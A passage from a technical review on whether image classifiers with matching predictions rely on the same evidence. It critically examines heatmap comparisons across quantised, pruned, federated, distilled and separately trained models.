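$$E_A = \begin{pmatrix} 13 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad E_B = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 13 \end{pmatrix}$$

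A's margin comes entirely from the top left and B's entirely from the bottom right, and their difference maps correlate at −1/3. Their ordinary heatmaps correlate at 0.93, so someone who looked only at those would conclude that the two models used nearly the same evidence.

### When two methods disagree about one model

Somani and Prasad, in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, ran several explanation methods on one ResNet-50. On PASCAL VOC images, the regions that Grad-CAM and LIME marked often had an intersection over union below 0.4.

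Some of this difference is expected, because Grad-CAM explains a logit and LIME explains a probability. If a wheel and a frame are each enough to keep the probability near 1, hiding one barely changes the probability, so LIME may give both low coefficients even though both contribute heavily to the logit. Somani and Prasad also observe that changing the random seed can change LIME's result.

How much two models appear to differ can depend on the heatmap method. When Rabbi and colleagues reduced EfficientNet-B0's weights to 8 bits, its Grad-CAM maps correlated with the originals at 0.670, but its LIME maps at only 0.228.

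Somani and Prasad suggest treating agreement between methods as a sign that their results are stable, but not as proof that they are correct. Agreement is a stronger sign when the methods work differently. Seven of the eight methods that Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested marked a region that the network couldn't use, so agreement among those seven would have been misleading.

Piland and colleagues show that someone can also manipulate a model's heatmaps by altering the model in a way that barely changes its outputs.

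### What a difference in heatmaps can establish

Suppose classifier A's heatmap peaks on the wheel and classifier B's on the kerb, and both networks end in pooling and one linear layer. To tell whether their evidence differs, we can compare their maps of the margin for "bicycle" over the same rival class, taken from the last feature grid before any ReLU or rescaling is applied to the maps. If those maps differ, the spatial evidence differs, because each map adds up exactly to its model's margin, apart from the biases, and anything the two classes share has cancelled.

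Even then, the difference is between cells of the final grid, and a cell over the kerb may be responding to the bottom of the wheel. One test is to hide the kerb in the photograph and run both models again. If B's margin falls and A's does not change, the models respond differently to that region, although the response may be partly to the patch covering it. The margin is a better measure than the probability, which may hardly change if it started close to 1.

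Ordinary single-logit heatmaps support weaker conclusions. A difference between two of them may come from a part of the logits that has no effect on any probability or, with a head like VGG-16's, from the averaging of gradients. The heatmaps can help in choosing which regions to hide, but the evidence is the result of hiding them. With LIME, it also helps to run the method several times on each model, using different random copies of the image, because a difference between two models means little if it is no larger than the difference between two runs on one of them.

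Rescaled heatmaps can't show how much evidence there is. A map with values of 2 and 1 looks the same after rescaling as one with values of 20 and 10, but the first adds up to a margin of 3 and the second to a margin of 30.

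## Do separately trained models that agree on outputs also agree on evidence?

Researchers have often compared heatmaps from separately trained models, but they have seldom checked how closely the models' outputs agreed on the same images. Most matched only the models' accuracy, and two classifiers that are each right on 90% of images can still give different labels on up to 20% of them. Even models that give the same label to every image can give very different probabilities. The lung-scan study by Poudel and Veksler is the nearest direct test of whether models with similar probabilities use the same evidence.

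### Near-equal probabilities on lung scans

Poudel and Veksler used 1,190 CT images from a public Iraqi dataset and trained three networks to separate cancer from non-cancer. The first was a small CNN of their own design, and the second was a ResNet-50 with a frozen backbone pretrained on ImageNet. The third was a vision transformer, which cuts the scan into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and processes them with attention layers that can combine information from all the patches.

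| Network | Backbone | Head | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | six convolutional layers, trained from scratch | flatten, 64 hidden units, 2 outputs | 97.91% |
| ResNet-50 | pretrained and frozen | flatten, 32 hidden units, 2 outputs | 98.61% |
| Transformer | eight attention layers, trained from scratch | flatten, 128 hidden units, 2 outputs | 93.75% |

They then ran LIME with 1,000 altered copies of each scan, using the same superpixels for all three networks. For each pair of networks, they computed the Pearson correlation between the probabilities and between the LIME maps.

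| Pair | Correlation of probabilities | Correlation of LIME maps |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.2535 |
| CNN and transformer | 0.99 | 0.2247 |
| ResNet-50 and transformer | 0.99 | 0.2442 |

Poudel and Veksler conclude that agreement in predictions is "a poor proxy for reasoning consistency". They also report that the highlighted superpixels lay mostly outside the lungs in misclassified scans and mostly inside them in correctly classified scans. The accuracies are consistent with 2, 3 and 9 errors on 144 test scans, so the finding about misclassified scans probably rests on about 14 errors. They don't count how many correctly classified scans also had their evidence outside the lungs.

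### What a correlation of 0.99 shows

In an easy two-class task, the labels alone push the correlation of probabilities towards 1. Suppose that half of the scans show cancer, and that two models both give an average probability of 0.95 to the cancer scans and 0.05 to the rest. Each model also adds its own random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the two models' noise is unrelated. The class averages lie 0.45 on either side of 0.5, so the labels give both models a shared variance of 0.45², or 0.2025. The noise adds 0.03², or 0.0009, which they don't share. The correlation is

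$$r = \frac{0.2025}{0.2025 + 0.0009} \approx 0.996$$

Among the cancer scans alone, the correlation is 0, so model A's confidence about one of these scans doesn't help predict model B's. Raising the noise to 0.045 still gives a correlation of 0.99 across all scans, so the study's figures could be high simply because all three networks had learned the labels. Separate correlations for the cancer scans and the other scans would have removed this effect, but Poudel and Veksler don't report them.

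The outputs in the example are still similar. With noise of 0.03, the two models' probabilities for a scan typically differ by about 0.04, which most people would call close agreement. But the example makes the low LIME correlations less surprising, because any networks that solve the task with confidence will give nearly equal probabilities, whatever evidence they rely on.

The error counts are also hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.99. If the transformer made 9 errors and the ResNet-50 made 2, they must have given different labels to at least 7 scans. Confident opposite answers on 7 of 144 scans would alone lower the correlation to about 0.90. So either both networks were unsure about most of those scans, or the correlation covers a smaller set of scans. Poudel and Veksler don't say how many scans it covers.

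The dataset may also have made the task easier than it looks. *Seeing Isn't Always Believing* (Panboonyuen, 2026) describes the same 1,190 images as slices from only 110 patients. Poudel and Veksler divided the images 80:10:10 and don't mention keeping each patient's slices together. If they split a patient's slices between the training and test sets, a network could have trained on slices almost identical to those in the test set, which would push its probabilities towards 0 and 1.

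Panboonyuen trained five networks on this dataset to classify slices as normal, benign or malignant. Their accuracies ranged from 83% to 89%. Panboonyuen then compared the networks' Grad-CAM maps by eye on ten slices. DenseNet-161 often highlighted the edges of the image, ResNet-50 highlighted broad areas, and a transformer usually marked the lesion. The networks' roughly equal accuracy doesn't show that they gave similar probabilities for those ten slices.

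### How much LIME varies on one model

Poudel and Veksler report no repeated LIME runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the networks and how much from LIME's random sampling. If the errors in separate runs are independent, the measured correlation between two models' maps is approximately

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho_A\, \rho_B}$$

where $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ are the correlations between repeated runs on each model. For noise to explain the whole gap, so that $r_{\text{true}}$ was 1, repeated runs on one network would have to correlate at only about 0.25.

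Published figures for repeated runs vary widely, but they are higher than that. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) ran LIME repeatedly on a ResNet-50 that classifies scanned documents. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.432 with Quickshift, the superpixel algorithm that Poudel and Veksler used, and 0.792 with SLIC, another common algorithm. With these values, the formula converts a measured correlation of 0.25 into a true correlation of about 0.58 for Quickshift or 0.32 for SLIC. The conversion is rough, because documents differ from CT scans and rank correlations differ from Pearson correlations.

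*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) found LIME unstable on ordinary photographs too. The study explained a ResNet-18's predictions for 100 ImageNet pictures, using ten random seeds for each. Even with more than 2,000 altered copies, two runs shared only 11 or 12 of their top 20 superpixels, an overlap score of about 0.4. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the weights on the altered copies. In their formula, hiding a single superpixel cuts a copy's weight to about one ten-millionth, so the penalty on large coefficients outweighs the data. However, the standard image software that Garreau and Mardaoui describe reduces the weights much less, so this explanation may not apply to ordinary LIME maps.

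Other results suggest that LIME is more stable. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), LIME was run ten times on each of 100 images with fixed superpixels, and the rankings of the top ten superpixels had a concordance of 0.889, where 1 is complete agreement. In the authenticity study by Re Depaolini and Hasson, LIME maps from separately trained heads on one backbone correlated at 0.76 to 0.88, despite LIME's own noise. If LIME was about as stable on the lung scans, the true correlation between the networks' maps would be around 0.3. Noise therefore probably explains part of the gap, but some real disagreement likely remains.

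LIME uses only a model's outputs, so if the maps differ by more than noise, the networks' probabilities differ when parts of the scan are missing. The three networks agreed on intact scans, so the remaining disagreement probably means that they responded differently to the loss of the same regions.

LIME can also miss evidence that two models share. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents, some of which carry a printed identification code that reveals their class. When LIME hid whole boxes of text, the code ranked as the most important region in 15 documents. With SLIC superpixels, which blend the code into its surroundings, the code ranked in the top five in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39. A small mark on a CT image could disappear from the maps in the same way, even if all three networks depended on it.

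### What the lung scans say about the head

All three heads in the lung study flatten their input and include a hidden layer, so none of them allows an exact division of the logit among locations. The transformer raises a further difficulty because it has no last convolutional layer. It turns a scan of 256 × 256 pixels into a 16 × 16 grid of patches with 64 numbers each. Its head reduces these 16,384 numbers to two probabilities, so it is certainly many-to-one, and the argument about lost dimensions still applies. But the definition of spatial evidence doesn't carry over, because eight layers of attention have already mixed information from the whole scan, and a position in the final grid needn't correspond to the same position in the scan.

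The study also can't show whether the heads caused the disagreement, because the backbones, the pretraining and the heads all changed together. If the kind of backbone mattered most, one might expect the two convolutional networks to agree with each other better than with the transformer, but their agreement was only slightly higher, at 0.25 against 0.22 and 0.24.

### Equal labels outside image classification

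The largest comparison of models that agree on labels uses tabular data instead of images. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets between models that predicted the same label. The predictions were explained with SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the input features. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the two models' feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5.

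Much depended on the kind of model. Models built from decision trees mostly agreed with one another, while a tree model and a linear model often didn't. In a linear model, the SHAP value of feature $j$ is

$$\varphi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$$

so a feature's credit depends only on its own value. A tree model can learn that two features matter jointly. If an outcome depends on education multiplied by experience, the tree model can credit each feature according to the value of the other. The linear model has to approximate the product and may spread the credit over related features. Thackshanaramana argues that more data won't close this gap as long as such joint effects exist.

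This result concerns equal labels, so it supports a weaker claim than the one about probabilities. Thackshanaramana notes that, for a given data distribution, SHAP values depend only on how a model maps inputs to outputs. Two models with identical scores for every possible input would therefore have identical SHAP values. The disagreement arises because models can assign the same labels with different scores. Tabular data also has no feature maps or pooling, so the result shows that classifiers can reach the same labels from different features without any of the components of an image classifier's head.

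### Equal accuracy on chest X-rays

Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, deliberately produced models of similar accuracy with different heatmaps. They started from a DenseNet-121 that detects 14 conditions in chest X-rays. For each condition tested, they fine-tuned one version to put its Grad-CAM map inside the region that radiologists had marked and another to put it outside. The loss for the first version was

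$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \lVert E(x) - M(x) \rVert^2$$

where $E(x)$ is the heatmap, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $M(x)$ is the radiologists' mask, with 1 inside the region and 0 outside. For the other version they replaced $M(x)$ with $1 - M(x)$. The hit rate in the table is the share of X-rays whose heatmap peaks inside the marked region.

| Condition | Model | AUC | Hit rate |
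|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Atelectasis | heatmap trained inside | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Atelectasis | heatmap trained outside | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | heatmap trained inside | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | heatmap trained outside | 0.87 | 0.00 |

For enlarged cardiomediastinum, the two fine-tuned models had the same AUC, but the hit rate was 93% for one and zero for the other. Equal AUC, like equal accuracy, does not show that two models agree on individual X-rays. A model with an AUC of 0.84 wrongly orders 16% of pairs of X-rays (one with the condition, one without). Two such models could order up to 32% of the pairs differently, and their probabilities for a single patient could be far apart.

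It is also uncertain how far the evidence moved. On a DenseNet, a Grad-CAM map from the last grid shows where in that grid the positive evidence lies, so the training must have shifted it. But each cell depends on a large area of the X-ray, so a network could learn to store the same information in different cells while still using the same part of the chest. The penalty acts only on the heatmap and hides none of the X-ray, so it doesn't force the network to use different regions.

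A larger experiment in the same paper suggests that Grad-CAM maps may be easier to change than the evidence itself. Baniecki and colleagues repeated the training with a DenseNet-201 and two transformers, using four explanation methods that trace the output back to the pixels. They measured the share of each heatmap's strongest pixels that lay inside the mask. For the DenseNets, this share differed by at most 0.06 between the two versions, averaged over the conditions, but for one of the transformers the difference reached 0.24. The AUCs also diverged in some cases, once to 0.76 and 0.61.

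### Training the same network again

The models compared so far differ in design or training objective. Changing only the random seed gives a stricter comparison. *Agree to Disagree* (Watson, Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2022), an early study of this kind, trained identical networks on chest X-rays with different seeds or a different order of training images. By the study's own measure, the networks' explanations were only about 33% consistent on average, compared with 94% for kernel methods, an older kind of classifier. Thackshanaramana points out that the study didn't measure whether the retrained networks agreed in their predictions, so some of the networks behind the 33% figure may have given quite different probabilities for the same X-ray.

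Newer work suggests that the instability depends on what one compares. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) acknowledges that individual maps vary with the seed, but reports that correlations between models' scores for whole regions stayed stable when ResNet-50 and InceptionV3 were retrained. Re Depaolini and Hasson found high agreement, but they retrained only the heads on a fixed backbone, and most of the learning happens in the backbone. A much more direct test would retrain whole classifiers, select the images with nearly equal probabilities, and compare the maps only on those images, but no such test seems to exist.

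### Showing one network what another relied on

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, used a method called cross-testing that doesn't require comparing two heatmaps. They asked whether the regions that matter to one network are enough for another:

1. A search method called iGOS++ finds the pixels that do most to restore network A's confidence in a picture.
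2. Starting from a blurred copy, the test reveals the original pixels in that order and shows each stage to network B.
3. B's average probability for the class becomes a score, scaled so that 0 matches the fully blurred picture and 1 matches the intact one.

The table gives average scores over 5,000 ImageNet pictures for five of the 19 networks. ConvNeXt-T is a recent convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, and Swin-T and DeiT-S are transformers.

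| Network tested | Regions from VGG-19 | From ResNet-50 | From ConvNeXt-T | From Swin-T | From DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Swin-T | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| DeiT-S | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 1.01 |

Every network scored best on its own regions, and networks of the same family tended to score well on each other's. The older CNNs, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, formed one group, with newer versions of ResNet-50, the ConvNeXts and the transformers in groups of their own. ConvNeXt-T scored fairly well on VGG-19's regions (0.82), but VGG-19 scored much worse on ConvNeXt-T's (0.65). Jiang and colleagues infer that the older networks use fewer features, most of which the newer ones use too. Another possible reason for the gap is that VGG-19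 handles partly blurred pictures less well because its training images were less varied.

These networks range in accuracy from 74.5% for VGG-19 to 82.1% for ConvNeXt-T, but a newer ResNet-50 called C2 (80.0%) and DeiT-S (79.9%) are almost equal. C2 scored 0.92 on its own regions and 0.79 on DeiT-S's, while DeiT-S scored 1.01 on its own and 0.83 on C2's. Networks with nearly equal accuracy can therefore rely on partly different regions, though their high scores on each other's regions suggest a good deal of overlap.

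However, the networks differed in their outputs as well as their evidence. Jiang and colleagues averaged the predictions of C2, ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T and got an accuracy of 82.9%, better than any of the three alone. Averaging can improve accuracy only if the networks make partly different mistakes.

The scores also depend on how well the search finds each network's important regions. With Score-CAM heatmaps instead of iGOS++, ConvNeXt-T scored 0.63 on its own regions and 0.75 on VGG-19's. This is probably because Score-CAM finds the important regions better in VGG-19 than in ConvNeXt-T, rather than because VGG-19's evidence mattered more to ConvNeXt-T than its own. The broad grouping of networks was the same under both methods, with one exception.

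In the same paper, Jiang and colleagues found that a change inside the backbone had a large effect on how a network combines evidence. They searched for small sufficient sets of patches, as in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, and counted how many smaller subsets of those still kept half of the network's confidence. A version of ConvNeXt-T had about 3,090 such subsets per picture. Replacing its layer normalisation with batch normalisation (both rescale the values inside a network) reduced the count to 673, while accuracy fell only from 81.3% to 80.8%. The counts also depend on what fills the hidden patches. Using grey instead of blur reduced the count for the standard ConvNeXt-T from 5,360 to 769.

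One comparison hints that training a network to match another's outputs might also make their evidence more similar. Regions from a distilled version of DeiT-S, trained partly to match a CNN's predictions, scored 0.79 on VGG-19, compared with 0.70 for regions from the ordinary version. But VGG-19's regions scored 0.85 on both versions. The distilled network also needs fewer patches for a confident prediction, 5.8 on average instead of 7.7, so its regions may just be more compact and easier for any network to recognise.

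## Does an altered model keep its evidence when it keeps its outputs?

Separately trained networks differ in their starting weights and often in their design or training data, any of which could explain why their heatmaps disagree. Altering a single trained network is a cleaner test. An unaltered copy would have identical outputs and evidence, so any difference comes from the one thing the experimenter changed. In a copy with rounded weights, channel 17 still responds to roughly the same things as in the original, and each weight in the copy's head corresponds to one in the original's.

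Engineers make such alterations mainly to fit networks onto small devices or to keep training data private. Quantisation stores each of a trained network's weights with fewer bits, and pruning sets many of them to zero. Federated training spreads training over several data holders, and distillation trains a small network to reproduce a large one's outputs. These last two methods produce newly trained networks, which are less closely tied to the original.

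### Fewer bits per weight

Rabbi and colleagues fine-tuned five pretrained networks on two small two-class tasks, pizza against steak (1,250 pictures) and motorbike against bicycle (1,000 pictures). They then rounded the weights to 8 bits, which allow 256 values, and to 4 bits, which allow 16, without retraining. Their rounding method, GPFQ, selects weights that change each layer's output as little as possible. The table compares each rounded network's heatmaps with the original's, averaged over both tasks.

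| Network | Grad-CAM correlation, 8 bits | Grad-CAM correlation, 4 bits | LIME correlation, 8 bits | LIME correlation, 4 bits | LIME overlap, 8 bits | LIME overlap, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.799 | 0.780 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.831 | 0.692 | 0.439 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.825 | 0.556 | 0.432 | 0.235 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.748 | 0.384 | 0.284 | 0.168 | 0.146 |
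| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.228 | 0.109 | 0.143 | 0.128 |

Overlap compares the top 20% of pixels in each map, and unrelated maps would score about 0.11. DenseNet161's maps hardly changed, even at 4 bits. For EfficientNet-B0 at 8 bits, the two LIME maps had an overlap of 0.143, which means they shared 25% of their top pixels, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Its Grad-CAM maps changed much less, partly because Grad-CAM explains a logit and LIME explains a probability.

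LIME's random sampling, a serious worry with the lung scans, is probably not the main cause. The same procedure gave DenseNet161 a correlation of 0.987, which would be impossible if separate runs on that network varied much. (Runs on EfficientNet-B0 could still be noisier, if its probability reacts only weakly when patches disappear.)

Rabbi and colleagues attribute EfficientNet-B0's fragility to compound scaling, its rule for choosing depth, width and input size together, but they don't test this. EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV2, the two networks with the lowest LIME scores, both use depthwise convolution, in which each filter reads only one channel. Such a filter typically has 9 or 25 weights, while an ordinary 3 × 3 filter over 512 channels has 4,608. GPFQ therefore has few other weights it can adjust to offset a rounding error, which may be a more likely cause of the fragility than compound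 scaling.

Rabbi and colleagues also cite earlier work on networks trained with rounded weights, in which EfficientNet-B0 was again highly sensitive. By contrast, *Resource-efficient medical image classification for edge devices* (2025) reports that quantised classifiers of endoscopy images kept clinically acceptable accuracy and robust saliency maps.

It is less clear how similar the outputs stayed. Rabbi and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal but give no accuracy figures, and they report probabilities only for the photograph of the bicycle and its rider. On that photograph, EfficientNet-B0's probability fell from 0.924 to 0.539 at 8 bits. In a two-class task, this means that its margin fell from 2.50 to 0.16, a drop of about 94%. The network still kept its label, so "same predictions" in the study's title means, at most, the same labels. VGG19 and DenseNet161, whose maps were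 the steadiest, stayed at 1.00 at every precision, though saturation could hide quite large changes in their margins.

The faithfulness results further complicate what the paper's title says. Rabbi and colleagues removed pixels from each picture in the order of importance given by the explanation map, then started from a blurred copy and restored them in the same order. If a map marks the pixels that matter, confidence falls quickly in the first test and rises quickly in the second. For Grad-CAM, the gap between average confidence in the two tests hardly changed on DenseNet161 (from 0.368 to 0.364 at 4 bits) and rose on EfficientNet-B0 (from 0.243 to 0.309 at 8 bits). LIME's gaps changed more, falling from 0.425 to 0.336 for VGG19 at 4 bits.

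Rabbi and colleagues conclude from this stability that quantisation does not noticeably change the features behind the original predictions. That doesn't follow, because each map's score depends on the network it explains. If the original relied on a wheel and the quantised copy on the kerb, both maps could be perfectly faithful. A better test would remove the regions that matter to the original and measure the copy's confidence, much as Jiang and colleagues did with separately trained networks.

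MobileNetV2's LIME gap was only 0.056 before any rounding, so the LIME maps barely identified the pixels that mattered even in the original model. Their disagreement after rounding is therefore weak evidence that the network itself changed.

### When the label flips

Rabbi and colleagues separately examined the pictures that the original network classified correctly and the rounded copy got wrong. On these pictures, the average correlation between the two versions' Grad-CAM maps was negative for every network. At 8 bits, it ranged from −0.626 to −0.051 on the food pictures and from −0.358 to −0.108 on the vehicles. The ranges at 4 bits were similar, and the overlap of the top pixels was generally below 0.12, close to chance. The map had therefore usually changed when the label flipped, but when the label stayed the same, the map could be almost identical or only loosely related, depending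 on the network.

Some of this asymmetry follows from arithmetic. A flip means the margin has changed sign, so the evidence or the biases must have changed. The label stays the same as long as the margin keeps its sign, even if the evidence changes. But a flip doesn't require the evidence to move to another part of the picture. If the margin starts at 0.1, tiny changes across the grid can take it to −0.1 and leave the map looking much the same.

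The correlations are also too negative to be explained by a peak moving to a different place. On a 7 × 7 grid, two concentrated maps with peaks in different places correlate at about −0.02. A correlation of −0.3 or −0.6 requires one map to be dark over much of the area where the other is bright.

This would happen if each map was computed for the label its own network predicted, and Rabbi and colleagues don't specify which class they used. In a two-class task, cross-entropy pushes the weights of the two classes in opposite directions by equal amounts, so the evidence for "steak" is roughly the evidence for "pizza" with its sign reversed. Suppose a 2 × 2 grid has evidence of 3, −1, −1 and 0 for "pizza", and therefore −3, 1, 1 and 0 for "steak". After Grad-CAM's ReLU, the two maps are 3, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 1, 0. Their correlation is −0.58, although both come from the same network and picture.

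DenseNet161's results suggest that something like this happened. Its Grad-CAM correlations at 8 bits averaged 0.977, with a standard deviation of 0.147. Correlations cannot exceed 1, so such a wide spread around such a high average suggests that a few maps, perhaps 2% of them, had almost nothing in common with the originals. But its LIME correlations had a standard deviation of only 0.008, so hardly any LIME map changed much. Both results could be explained if some probabilities fell from just above 0.5 to just below it, and Grad-CAM switched to the other class while LIME did not. Blank Grad-CAM maps are another possible explanation. A flipped label is still a good reason to check the evidence, but these correlations probably exaggerate how much the evidence changed.

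Flipped labels alone can't explain EfficientNet-B0's low average correlation of 0.670, which covers all the pictures. If its Grad-CAM maps had stayed identical wherever the label held and correlated at −0.3 wherever it flipped, about a quarter of the labels would have had to flip to produce that average. That would be more than a marginal loss of accuracy. Many of its maps must therefore have changed while the label stayed the same.

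### Removing weights

Pruning can remove a large share of a network's weights before its accuracy suffers. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, pruned ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 classifiers of chest X-rays and skin lesions, removing up to 95% of the weights. They compared four ways of choosing what to remove:

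- L1 pruning removes the smallest weights.
- Random pruning removes weights by chance.
- SNIP keeps the weights whose removal would most affect the training loss.
- GraSP keeps the weights that best preserve the gradients that training needs.

With L1 pruning, the Grad-CAM maps stayed almost identical to the original network's when few weights were removed. At high levels of pruning, the accuracy and the maps collapsed at the same time. With SNIP, the maps gradually became less like the original's. With GraSP, they changed immediately and then stabilized. Masking the regions that GraSP's maps highlighted still lowered the network's confidence, so the maps remained faithful. A pruned network can therefore come to rely on different regions than the original did.

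Khalid and colleagues trained the SNIP and GraSP networks after pruning them but didn't train the L1 and random networks after pruning. The extra training could account for much of the difference, so the comparison doesn't establish that SNIP and GraSP choose weights better.

The paper attributes the collapse of the Grad-CAM maps to a loss of gradients. After L1 pruning removed 95% of the weights from the chest X-ray ResNet-50, only 3.4% of the values in the feature maps were near zero, but almost all the gradients that Grad-CAM uses were below 0.0001. If Grad-CAM is applied to the feature maps just before pooling, each of those gradients is one of the head's weights divided by 49. The feature maps were still active, but the head had almost no weights left to use them.

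The figures for random pruning support this reading. In the unpruned network, 29.2% of the gradients were already near zero. Removing 95% of the head's weights at random, and leaving the rest alone, should raise the share to

$$0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.292 = 0.965$$

and Khalid and colleagues report 96.5%. So in this case the head does seem to be responsible for the loss of the maps. But a head with almost no weights gives nearly the same output for every picture, so the network has lost its useful outputs as well as its evidence.

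Lighter pruning sometimes makes maps look better. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) pruned a ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes. Accuracy was 84.2% before pruning and stayed between 83.1% and 85.6% with up to 70% of the weights removed. They computed two kinds of map from pixel gradients. The simpler kind was most concentrated with about 10% of the weights removed, and the other, integrated gradients, with about 20%.

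The visual patterns that mattered most for the class "parachute" were at first mainly coloured canopies against the sky. Once 30% of the weights had been removed, canopies increasingly shared a pattern with water scenes and unrelated textures. Accuracy at that point was 85.6%, the highest recorded, so it did not reflect the change.

After each round of pruning, Suwal and colleagues reset the remaining weights to their values before training and trained the network again, so this is not quite a test of an altered copy. They measured how concentrated and how faithful the maps were, but did not compare them directly with the original network's maps. A sharper map still differs from the original, even if it is easier to read.

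Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller is Better*, judged by eye that pruned traffic-sign classifiers produced clearer maps. Their numerical measure of how concentrated the maps were gave this little support. It changed by at most 0.01 for networks pruned after training, and fell by more than 0.2 for some networks pruned before training. They argue that pruning refines which features a map shows without concentrating it, but the measurements don't demonstrate this.

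The same paper describes a more worrying experiment by Hanxiao Tan, who removed the neurons that mattered least to a network's predictions without retraining it. The predictions stayed the same, but the explanations could collapse. Of all the pruning results, this comes closest to showing explanation maps that change while the outputs don't, though the collapse might be due to the explanation methods as much as to a change in the evidence.

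### Training across several data holders

In federated training, each data holder trains a copy of the network on its own pictures and sends back only the weights. A server averages them, giving more influence to holders with more pictures, and sends the result out for another round:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

where $w_k$ are the weights from holder $k$, $n_k$ is its number of pictures and $n$ is the total.

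Shahid and Mehboob (2026), in *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?*, trained an EfficientNet-B4 to recognise faked faces, first on all the data together and then with the data split among five simulated holders. A parameter, α, controlled how alike the holders' data were, from a similar mixture of fakes for each holder at 1.0 to mostly one kind each at 0.1. In the table, overlap compares the top 20% of each Grad-CAM map with the top 20% of the centrally trained network's map. Faithfulness is the average fall in the probability of "fake" as the most important pixels are removed.

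| Training | Accuracy | Overlap with central network | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 97.31% | – | 0.069 |
| Federated, α = 1.0 | 96.68% | 0.513 | 0.166 |
| Federated, α = 0.5 | 95.31% | 0.547 | 0.108 |
| Federated, α = 0.3 | 94.43% | 0.534 | 0.049 |
| Federated, α = 0.1 | 78.42% | 0.132 | −0.010 |

The first two networks made errors on 2.69% and 3.32% of the pictures, so they must have given the same label to at least 94% of them. Their maps shared about 68% of their top pixels, which is substantial agreement, but about a third of each map's top region differed even though nearly all the labels matched.

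Federated training may not have caused that difference. Shahid and Mehboob didn't train a second central network, and two central runs with different random seeds might overlap no more than this. The overlap also hardly changed between α = 1.0 and α = 0.3, while accuracy fell by more than two percentage points. They don't report how close the networks' probabilities were.

They suggest that averaging the holders' weights may have made the maps more faithful, since the score more than doubled at α = 1.0. The increase could also reflect a change in how the network classifies a blank picture, which partly determines the score because the test hides 10% of the pixels, then 20%, and so on until the whole face is gone at the tenth step. A network that classifies a blank picture as fake would score poorly however good its map was. Hiding the pixels in random order as well would have separated the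 two effects.

The overlap fell almost to chance at α = 0.1 and stayed there when Shahid and Mehboob extended training from 10 rounds to 30. They describe these maps as misleading, because hiding the highlighted regions slightly raised the probability of "fake". But the scores varied much less between pictures than at the other settings (a standard deviation of 0.06 instead of about 0.3), which suggests that the probability hardly changed whichever regions were hidden. Five-sixths of the videos in the dataset are fake, so if the face pictures had the same proportions, a program that always answered "fake" would be right about 83% of the time. This network was right only 78% of the time, so its outputs had failed as well as its maps, as happened with extreme pruning.

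### Copying a teacher's probabilities

Distillation deliberately aims for matching outputs. A large trained network, the teacher, supplies probabilities for each training picture, and a smaller network, the student, learns to reproduce them. The usual loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{KD}} = \tau^2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S)$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the two networks' probabilities and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The temperature $\tau$ divides the logits before the softmax, which makes the probabilities less extreme. The gradient for the student's logits is $\tau(p_S - p_T)$. Once the probabilities match on a picture, the gradient is zero and that picture teaches the student nothing more, even if the teacher used the wheel and the student used the road.

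How much of the teacher's evidence distillation passes on to the student depends on how well the training pictures separate one cue from another. If the teacher recognises a bicycle by its wheel and the student relies on the road, the student will give the wrong probability for a bicycle in a kitchen, and training on that picture will push it to change. But if bicycles always appear on roads in the training set, nothing in the loss favours the wheel.

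Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024) tested the unfavourable case in *Good Teachers Explain*, using waterbirds and landbirds that appeared only in their usual habitats during training, as in Setpal and Liu's experiment. The teacher was a ResNet-50 that had already been trained to rely more on the bird and less on the background. In one example, the teacher and student both classified birds correctly in their usual habitat, although the student's map highlighted the background. This difference affected classification only when the birds appeared in the wrong habitat.

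To pass on the evidence as well, they added a second term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{KD}} + \lambda\,\big(1 - \cos(E_T, E_S)\big)$$

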